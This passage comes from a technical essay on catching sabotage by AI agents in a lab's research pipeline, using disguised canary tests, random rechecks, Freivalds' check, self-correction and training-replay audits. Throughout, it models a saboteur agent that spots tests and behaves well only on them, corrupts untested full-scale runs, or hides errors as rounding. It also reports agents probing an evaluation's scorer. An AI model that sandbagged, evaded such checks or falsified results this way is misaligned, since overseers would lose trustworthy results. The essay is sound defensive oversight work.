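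They solved both problems by passing every file, edited or not, through one program that removed the old summaries and wrote the same kind of header, with the timestamp set to zero. If the program had cleaned only the edited files, a clean header would have been a sign of editing. A laboratory should likewise send its real jobs and its tests through the same software, so that both carry any traces it leaves.

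When Agnese and colleagues salted the CDMSlite dark-matter data with fake events, they kept the fakes from standing out by replacing only the waveform of each chosen event and leaving its timestamp and other metadata alone. Events in that experiment are numbered consecutively, so adding new ones would have meant working around the numbering. The times of the fakes also followed the detector's real running time, because a fake from an hour when the detector was off would have been obvious.

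LIGO relied on an honour code rather than concealing its injections. *LIGO Virgo firedrills* explains that the evidence of an injection stays in the recorded data, which has about 200,000 channels, and that the code forbids analysts to look at the channels concerned. Evans, in *Following GW150914 Through the DARM Signal Chain*, calls blind injections "only blind by convention", since any member of the collaboration could break the rules and look. An analyst could also spot an injection without the injection channel, because the detector's control system filters out certain frequencies almost completely, and an injected signal stands out by having content at those frequencies. In 2015, scientists who asked to check the blind-injection channel were told "Go right ahead", according to slides from LIGO (2017).

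LIGO could rely on an honour code because its analysts wanted a fair test of their own methods. A corrupt agent has no reason to follow one, and it may find clues that a task is a test in any log, folder or database it can read. The laboratory therefore has to block access to these records with file permissions rather than instructions.

### Building a blind test

The laboratory's own unpublished work is the best source of blind tests. A finished experiment whose result people have already checked has a known answer that no model can have learned in training. It is also untidy in the way real work is, with odd file names and settings that somebody changed halfway through. The tester renames the methods, plants an effect if the test needs one and resubmits the job. This works only if the agents cannot access the original, because they may otherwise find it in old project folders and copy the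 result.

A test job's context needs as much attention as its content. A real job has an owner, a priority, a place in a longer project and usually somebody waiting for the result, so a test that lacks these is easy to pick out. Houston's firearms tests have a gap of this sort. The police enter real cartridge cases into a national ballistics database before the laboratory examines them, but the quality division has to keep fake evidence out of the database, so it can only imitate the packaging that this step leaves behind. An examiner who looked for the database entry would not find one. An AI laboratory controls its own databases, so it can give a test a complete history, provided that it removes the history afterwards.

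Each test should run only once, because a component can store a fingerprint of every input and behave well whenever an input repeats. An agent that has seen a test fail can also learn what tests look like. At 500 real runs a day and one canary per 50 real runs, single use requires 3,650 new tests a year. The laboratory completes about 182,500 real runs a year, so it would have to convert 2% of them into tests.

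Using each canary only once conflicts with the earlier advice to run a canary 20 times and calculate control limits from the results. The laboratory can instead produce many variants from one template, run some of them on a trusted system that the suspect component cannot reach, and use the spread of their results to set limits for the rest. It can also keep its repeated, declared canaries for accidental faults, which do not adapt to repeated tests. These canaries take fewer resources, and their long history makes small drifts easier to see.

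The answers and the list of tests belong on a separate system, which receives the pipeline's reports and scores them. The tests should carry no mark. Houston's staff sometimes label bullets with an ultraviolet pen so that they can tell which gun fired each one. Twelve comparisons were useless because nobody had marked the bullets or the ink had rubbed off. An examiner with an ultraviolet lamp could also read the marks. A digital test doesn't need a mark, because the scoring system can identify the file by a stored fingerprint.

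Finally, the tester should commit to the answer before the run. LIGO sealed its answer in an envelope until the searches were complete. A laboratory can do the same with a hash function. The tester writes down the expected result, the tolerance band and a long random string, and publishes only the SHA-256 hash. After the run, the tester publishes the text, and anyone can confirm that it has the same hash. Without the random string, an agent facing a test with only a few possible answers, such as "better", "worse" and "no difference", could hash each one and see which matched. The published hash also prevents the tester from widening the band after seeing the result.

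The method for making tests can be public. CDMSlite's analysts knew exactly how their colleagues would make the fake events, including the range for each parameter, but not the values their colleagues drew. This is safer than hiding the method, because a method is hard to keep secret for years, whereas the laboratory can draw new random values for every test.

### AI agents as test-takers

Measurements published since 2025 show that leading models can tell evaluations from ordinary use at rates well above chance, although the rate varies widely with the model and the kind of test. Some agents also investigate the test itself. In August 2026, METR reported that the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face during a security evaluation in July seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked.

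A laboratory can measure how well it has disguised its tests by trying to detect them. It removes the labels from 100 tests and 100 real jobs, then has a separate model, or a simple classifier trained on earlier jobs, sort them. Guessing would get 100 of the 200 right, give or take 7. A score of 130 would show that something distinguishes the tests from the real jobs, and the features the classifier used would help the laboratory find it.

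A score near 100 is less reassuring, because a saboteur only needs to identify some jobs that are certainly real. Suppose one real job in ten is a full-scale training run and none of the tests is. A sorter that labels every full-scale run as real and everything else as a test gets ten of 100 real jobs and all 100 tests right. That total of 110 could come from guessing, but a saboteur who knows this difference can corrupt every full-scale run without touching a test.

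Houston's programme has gaps of this kind. Its fingerprint tests always involve burglaries, car thefts and other non-violent crimes, because prints from violent crimes also go to state and federal databases, where the fake identities would cause trouble. An examiner who knew this could be sure that a murder case was real. The low recognition rate measures only how often analysts spotted a test, so it does not reveal this weakness.

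### How recognition affects the damage

The earlier formula for canaries that trigger a flaw less often than real runs do also applies when a pipeline can tell canaries from real work. In that formula, one canary follows every R real runs, and the flaw activates on a fraction a of real runs and a fraction b of canaries. If every canary that triggers the flaw fails visibly, the flaw corrupts an average of R × a/b real results before a canary fails.

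For example, a corrupt agent might try to sabotage 10% of all jobs but skip any canary it recognises. The table again assumes R = 50 and 500 real runs a day.

| Canaries recognised | a | b | Average corrupted results | Average time until a canary fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% | 50 | 1 day |
| 6%, as in Houston | 10% | 9.4% | 53 | 1 day |
| 50% | 10% | 5% | 100 | 2 days |
| 90% | 10% | 1% | 500 | 10 days |
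| 99% | 10% | 0.1% | 5,000 | 100 days |
| All | 10% | 0% | No limit | Never |

When b is close to a, a few recognised tests do little harm. Houston's 6% recognition rate would raise the average damage only from 50 results to 53, so a laboratory with a rate that low would gain almost nothing by disguising its tests better. If the agent recognises nine canaries in ten, the damage grows tenfold. The laboratory could compensate by running ten times as many canaries, but that would mean one for every five real runs, or a sixth of all its runs.

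Extra canaries don't help when *b* is zero, and *b* can be zero for one type of work even if it is close to *a* for the whole pipeline. The next table divides a laboratory's work into four types and shows what happens if a flaw affects every run of one type.

| Type of run | Share of real runs (a) | Share of canaries (b) | Average corrupted results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small training runs | 60% | 80% | 38 |
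| Evaluations with short answers | 25% | 18% | 69 |
| Evaluations with long answers | 12% | 2% | 300 |
| Full-scale training runs | 3% | 0% | No limit |

This laboratory chose its canaries because they need few resources, which leaves the resource-intensive work unprotected. fast16 exploited the same habit by altering only full-scale simulations. If the laboratory distributes its canaries in proportion to its real work, a flaw confined to any one of the four types will corrupt an average of 50 results. No other distribution gives a lower figure for the worst-protected type, because giving one type more than its share leaves another with less.

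The laboratory may not want equal protection, however. Fifty corrupted small runs are a nuisance, but 50 corrupted full-scale runs could include every result a company uses to decide whether to release a model. Making 20% of the canaries full-scale would cut the number of corrupted full-scale runs to 7.5, but would use considerably more compute.

Canaries can match real work on average and still miss a fault. Suppose 88% of real answers have 200 words and 12% have 2,000, for a mean of 416. If every canary answer has 416 words, the mean is the same, but no canary answer is long enough to exceed the grader's time limit. For the harness that loses long answers, a would be 12% and b would be zero.

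A saboteur's trigger could use features other than length and scale, such as the team, the kind of processor, the file format, or any combination of these. Ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 combinations, so 3,650 canaries a year would average fewer than four for each. The tester can cover the combinations without listing them by choosing real jobs at random and converting them into tests. A combination that occurs in 3% of real work will then occur in about 3% of the tests, even if nobody but the saboteur has thought of it. The tester still has to disguise whatever the conversion changes, such as the planted answers and the new names.

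## Verifying real results directly

A disguised test stops working once the corrupt component can recognise it. A laboratory can avoid this problem by waiting until the pipeline has reported its real results, then recomputing a random sample of them. Since the laboratory has not yet chosen the sample when the component runs a job, the job contains no clue about whether it will be checked.

### Choosing the results to recheck

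Before any results are selected for checking, the pipeline must store each one with its data, code, settings, seeds and raw outputs where the agents can't change them. Otherwise an agent that learns its result was selected could correct a false result before anyone looks. The selection must also be unpredictable. If an agent can read the random seed used for the selection, it can work out which results won't be checked and could be falsified without being caught.

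If the laboratory rechecks each result with probability q, and a recheck always exposes a corrupted result, the chance of missing all m corrupted results is (1 − q)^m. With 5% of results rechecked and 40 corrupted, this is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%.

| Corrupted results | Chance of missing all, 1% rechecked | 5% rechecked | 20% rechecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 95% | 80% |
| 10 | 90% | 60% | 11% |
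| 40 | 67% | 13% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.6% | under 0.01% |

These figures are the same whether the 40 results are among 1,000 or 100,000, and whatever trigger the saboteur used. If a fraction q of results is rechecked, a flaw corrupts 1/q results on average before a recheck finds one. Rechecking 2% of results limits that average to 50. Running one canary per 50 real runs would do the same if the pipeline could never recognise the canary.

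A small error may go unnoticed in a recheck because correct runs also differ from one another. If rechecking detects only half of the corrupted results it covers, the chance of missing all 40 rises from 13% to 36%.

If the laboratory rechecks a random 5% of results, a saboteur who falsifies a single result escapes detection 95% of the time. The laboratory should therefore recheck every result that decides something important, such as whether to release a model, and 5% of the rest. If ten of the day's 500 results are important, this takes about 35 rechecks, or 7% of the results. A result can also become important later, so the laboratory should recheck any result before adopting it as a baseline.

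### Recomputing a result independently

The person or agent doing the recheck should set the tolerance first and start with the step that takes the least compute. For Method A, the useless safety training that makes answers longer, that step is marking the 1,000 stored answers again with a separately written harness. The recheck would count 200 of the 1,000 as harmful, whereas the original harness reported 80 of 880. Both harnesses mark the same answers, so their results should differ only where the graders' judgement differs.

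If these figures agree, the next step is to have the stored model answer the requests again, and the last is to retrain the model. New answers vary by chance. With a true failure rate of 20% and 1,000 requests each time, the difference between two measurements has a standard deviation of 1.8 percentage points, so a limit of three standard deviations allows a difference of 5.4 points. The harness's error of 10.9 points would still be detectable, but an error of three points would not.

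The recomputation can reveal a fault only in something that it doesn't share with the original.

| What differs | How to change it | Fault this could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Another type of processor, on a separate network | A faulty core, or malware that spreads to neighbouring machines, as fast16 did |
| Libraries | A different training framework and a separate harness | A wrong gradient, or answers lost without a warning |
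| Data copy | A new download from the original source | Altered or missing examples |
| Model | A grader from another developer | A backdoor or bias in the first grader |
| Staff | People or agents with no part in the study | A misread instruction or an invented result |

Changing everything at once gives the best chance of finding a shared fault, but a disagreement then has many possible causes.

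An exact comparison is harder when the two runs differ more. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a system that reruns a language model and accepts the answer only if every byte matches. Its operators have to use the same version of the graphics driver each time and turn off all sources of random variation. The comparison will detect an altered answer, but it can't detect a fault in the driver because both runs use it. A laboratory can do an exact rerun to confirm that the recorded result wasn't altered, then recompute it with different software, allowing small differences, to test the components.

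### Programs that fail on the same inputs

A second program helps only if it doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes. Engineers of critical systems have long run several versions of a program together and accepted the majority answer, a method called N-version programming. Estimates of its reliability assumed that programs written separately would also fail independently.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this assumption with 27 programs, each written by a student at one of two universities. The students worked from the same specification without discussing the work with one another. The programs had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each passed 200 acceptance tests and then ran on a million random cases, and the researchers compared its output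 with that of a heavily tested 28th program.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, compared with the roughly 127 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures had been independent. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

Some students made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when the computer rounds the numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, not only when it is zero. About half of the faults involved two or more programs, including several faults in the program written by the student with the most experience of such systems.

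The published counts imply that when one program failed, a second program chosen at random to recheck it would also have failed 1.8% of the time. That is about 36 times the rate expected if failures were independent, but the second program would still have been right 98% of the time. The rate varied widely between pairs. Version 20 failed in all 323 cases where version 8 failed, although the two came from different universities. A recheck could still have caught some of these errors, because two programs that fail on the same input don't necessarily give the same wrong answer.

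The experiment used one small problem, and the longest program had about 1,000 lines. Knight and Leveson concluded only that separate versions may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that they are useless. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems require. By the earlier rule of 3/f, it would take about three billion passing tests to show with 95% confidence that two programs fail together less than once in a billion cases.

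N-version programming used to take about N times as much work as writing one program. Language models have greatly reduced the work of writing extra versions, and people have begun experimenting with the method again, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). But two agents that use the same model were trained on the same data, so they may share more misconceptions than two students do. The laboratory should use models from different developers and ask for different algorithms. For example, a program that tests whether three points form a triangle of zero area never has to consider the angle of 180 degrees.

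### Checking a matrix product

Some results are much easier to check than to compute. Most of the arithmetic in a neural network is matrix multiplication, and in 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds found a fast way to check a matrix product without repeating the multiplication.

Suppose a library multiplies two n × n matrices, A and B, and returns C. The checker picks a random vector r whose entries are each 0 or 1 with equal probability. It computes Br, multiplies A by the result to get A(Br), and compares this with Cr. If the two vectors differ, C is wrong.

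Ji, Mascagni and Li (2017), in *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification*, describe a fault that a comparison of row and column totals misses. The rows of A are (2, 3) and (3, 4), and those of B are (1, −6) and (1, 6), so the rows of the product AB are (5, 6) and (7, 6). A memory fault swaps the product's two columns, giving (6, 5) and (6, 7). The row totals are unchanged, and so are the column totals, because both columns add up to 12. Freivalds' check gives the following results.

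| Random vector r | A(Br) | Cr with the columns swapped | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Missed |
| (1, 1) | (11, 13) | (11, 13) | Missed |
| (1, 0) | (5, 7) | (6, 6) | Caught |
| (0, 1) | (6, 6) | (5, 7) | Caught |

One round misses this fault half the time, and no fault is missed more often. If C is wrong, the matrix AB − C has a nonzero entry, say in row i and column j. Changing the jth entry of r from 0 to 1 changes the product of row i with r, whatever the other entries of r are. At most one of the two values can therefore make that product zero and hide the fault. With a new random vector each round, the chance of missing the fault in k rounds is at most 1/2^k, which is less than one in a million for 20 rounds.

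Each round multiplies a matrix by a vector three times, which takes about 3n² multiplications of numbers, while the standard method of computing the product takes n³. For n = 4,096, 20 rounds take about 60n² multiplications, roughly 1/68 as many as recomputing the product. *Efficiently Correcting Matrix Products* (2016) also gives a method for repairing a product with one wrong entry in time proportional to n².

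The check works on every product in the real computation, and because it examines only the output, it would work even if the library contained an undetectable backdoor. But the checker must choose r after the library returns C, because a saboteur who already knew r could add errors that cancel when multiplied by r. The checker also needs its own code for multiplying a matrix by a vector, which is short enough for a person to read.

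Because of rounding, A(Br) and Cr usually differ slightly even when C is correct, so the checker has to allow a tolerance ε. Ji and colleagues draw the entries of r from a normal distribution instead of using 0 and 1. In exact arithmetic, a wrong product would then pass with probability zero. With a tolerance, the chance that it passes one round is at most 2Φ(ε/σ) − 1, where σ is the square root of the sum of squared errors in the worst row of C.

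If σ is 100 times the tolerance, this chance is 0.8%, and two rounds reduce it to less than 0.01%. If σ equals the tolerance, it can be as high as 68% per round, so the checker needs many rounds. If σ is a tenth of the tolerance, the fault will almost always pass, however many rounds the checker runs. A saboteur can hide errors that look like rounding, and has more room to do so in AI training than in most scientific computing, because training often uses numbers with only two or three significant digits.

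### Correcting a program without finding its fault

Freivalds' check can show that a product is wrong but doesn't supply the right one. Self-correction gets right answers from a program that is sometimes wrong, as in the earlier example of adding 17 and 25 without having the program compute that sum. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld published the general method in 1993, and *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) summarizes it.

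The method is simplest for a linear function, where f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r) and therefore f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r). Suppose a program should multiply a number by 7 and keep the last two digits, but a saboteur has made it return 0 for x = 12. The user picks a random r from 0 to 99, say 55, and runs the program on x + r = 67 and r = 55. It returns 69 and 85. The difference is −16, which is equal to 84 modulo 100, the correct answer for x = 12.

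Each question on its own is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99, so a trigger on 12 no longer singles out the user's real question. The trigger still fires if r is 0 or 12, a 2% chance, so the user again repeats the calculation with different random numbers and takes the majority answer.

The user first has to confirm that the program is usually right, by testing whether f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y) for random pairs x and y. A program that multiplied by 8 would also pass, so they also check that adding 1 to a random x raises the answer by 7. These tests only have to show that errors are rare enough for the majority to be right, even if they never find the trigger.

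A corrupt program that stores the questions it receives could subtract 55 from 67 and recover the 12. The user should therefore send the two questions to separate copies of the program that can't communicate.

Self-correcting a matrix product takes four library calls instead of two. With random matrices R and S, AB = (A + R)(B + S) − (A + R)S − R(B + S) + RS. The corrupt library never multiplies A by B directly, but each attempt takes at least four times as much work as the original product. Running Freivalds' check on every product and self-correcting only when one fails takes less computation.

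The method is harder to use on a machine-learning model, whose inputs usually have a limited range. If inputs run from 0 to 1, the real input x is 0.1 and r is 0.95, then x + r is 1.05, where nobody has measured the model's accuracy. In their work on removing undetected backdoors, Goldwasser and colleagues solve this by choosing two random inputs that lie on a straight line with the real one. Each looks, on its own, like any other random input. They extend the line through the model's two answers to estimate the answer at the real input, then repeat the process and take the median of the estimates.

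With many input features, the two random inputs tend to lie close to each other and far from the real one, so small errors grow as the line gets longer. To guarantee an error below δ with n features, the model must be accurate to within δ/(20n) on most inputs. For an error below 1 with 1,000 features, it must be accurate to within 1/20,000. When any noise in the correct answers is harmless, a refined method modestly reduces this growth, from a factor of about n to about n^0.9. For polynomials of degree d, errors can grow by a factor of about (nd²)^d, ignoring constants, which is 1,600 for ten features and d = 2.

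These guarantees assume nothing about how the saboteur built the model, and the user can measure the model's average accuracy on random examples. However, they require the correct answers to be close to one of the simple rules mentioned earlier, and the inputs to have a known distribution, such as one spread evenly over a convex region. For some functions of yes-or-no features, including shallow decision trees, Goldwasser and colleagues can instead build a complete clean model. They use the suspect model only to find which combinations of features matter, then estimate the importance of each combination from new data.

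### Replaying training runs

*SciCheck* (2026) points out that two correct training runs with different random starting weights reach different, equally valid models. A laboratory therefore can't verify a model by training another and expecting the same weights. But a few steps of training are reproducible, apart from rounding, if the verifier knows the starting weights, the optimizer's state and the exact data. The trainer can save copies of the model during the run and record a hash of each. Afterwards, the verifier repeats some randomly chosen segments and compares the results.

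An exact match requires control over rounding. *ReplayAudit* (2026) replayed 2,100 steps of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and reproduced every step bit for bit. Making the arithmetic repeatable made each step take about 9% to 13% longer.

Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, went further and made the steps reproducible on different kinds of hardware. Their software adds numbers in the same order on every machine and calculates each random number from its position in a fixed sequence. Where machines treat numbers differently, they all match the least capable one. For example, Apple's graphics processors replace extremely small numbers with zero, so the other processors do the same. An auditor can then repeat a step from a 48-processor cluster on a single consumer device.

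This requires far more compute. The team trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model on six machines over 29.5 days. Its software ran about five times slower than ordinary optimized training, or 6.7 times slower when it also hashed the model's state at every step. On one machine, with the number format that most laboratories use, training was 12.2 times slower. The team could therefore train on only about a tenth as much data as a comparable open model had used, and its model did worse on benchmarks.

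*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) records a small fingerprint of the weights at every step and replays a random 1% of the steps. For a model with 2 billion parameters on two GPUs, this increased running time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%.

| System | What it tested | What the verifier compares | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ReplayAudit* | Fine-tuning, 7 to 14 billion parameters | Exact weights | 9% to 13% |
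| Liu and Sharma | Training, up to 2 billion parameters | A fingerprint at every step and a replay of 1% | Up to 19% |
| Donaghy and colleagues | A full training run, 1.6 billion parameters | Exact weights, on different hardware | About 400%, or 570% with hashes |

The earlier sampling formula also applies to replayed steps. If a saboteur alters 300 steps and the verifier replays 1% of the run, the chance of missing all of them is 5%. If the saboteur alters only one step, the chance is 99%. Liu and Sharma detected nearly all data substitutions large enough to plant a backdoor, but they spread the altered data evenly over the run. A saboteur could concentrate it in a few steps. Donaghy and colleagues note that a few data points can be enough for a backdoor, so they propose having many volunteers replay different steps until they have covered all of the run's roughly 85,000 steps.

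In the fingerprint system, a small, deliberately obscure program on the trainer's machine signs the records. The system also assumes that the trainer can't alter or imitate this program, which is a weak point if the suspected saboteur is an agent with full control of the machine. A cryptographic proof for every step would avoid the assumption, but Liu and Sharma consider such proofs too slow for large models.

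Exact replay is hard to combine with the software that makes training fast, so *OVIG* (2026) accepts small differences between the original gradients and those from a replay on other hardware. It doesn't rely only on the distance between the final weights, because rounding differences grow during a long segment and leave a saboteur more room to hide a change. The choice between an exact rerun and a recomputation is similar. An exact replay catches the smallest alteration, but both runs in *OPEN-1B* use the same arithmetic library, so a mistake in the library would produce the same wrong weights each time.

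### Bad designs and questions without structure

A replay confirms that the trainer followed the declared recipe, but the recipe may be bad. If an agent trains Method B with far too low a learning rate, as in the earlier example, an exact replay will reproduce every weight, and a second team that follows the same plan with different software will find the same unfair result. For important questions, the laboratory can give the second team only the question and let it design its own experiment. That team would probably choose a sensible learning rate and find that Method B works. But two sound designs can disagree, so a mismatch between different designs is weaker evidence of a fault than a mismatch between two runs of the same plan.

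Freivalds' check and self-correction need a mathematical rule that connects one answer to others. Matrix products, sums and averages have such rules, but the question of whether Method A makes a model safer does not, because nobody knows how to work out the answer from experiments on two random-looking methods. A grader's judgement of harm has no such rule either, so the laboratory needs people to mark a random sample of the real answers. If the grader gets 2% of answers wrong, a sample of 150 has a 95% chance of including at least one mistake. But if careful people also disagree about 2% of the answers, they may not be able to tell the grader's mistakes from their own.
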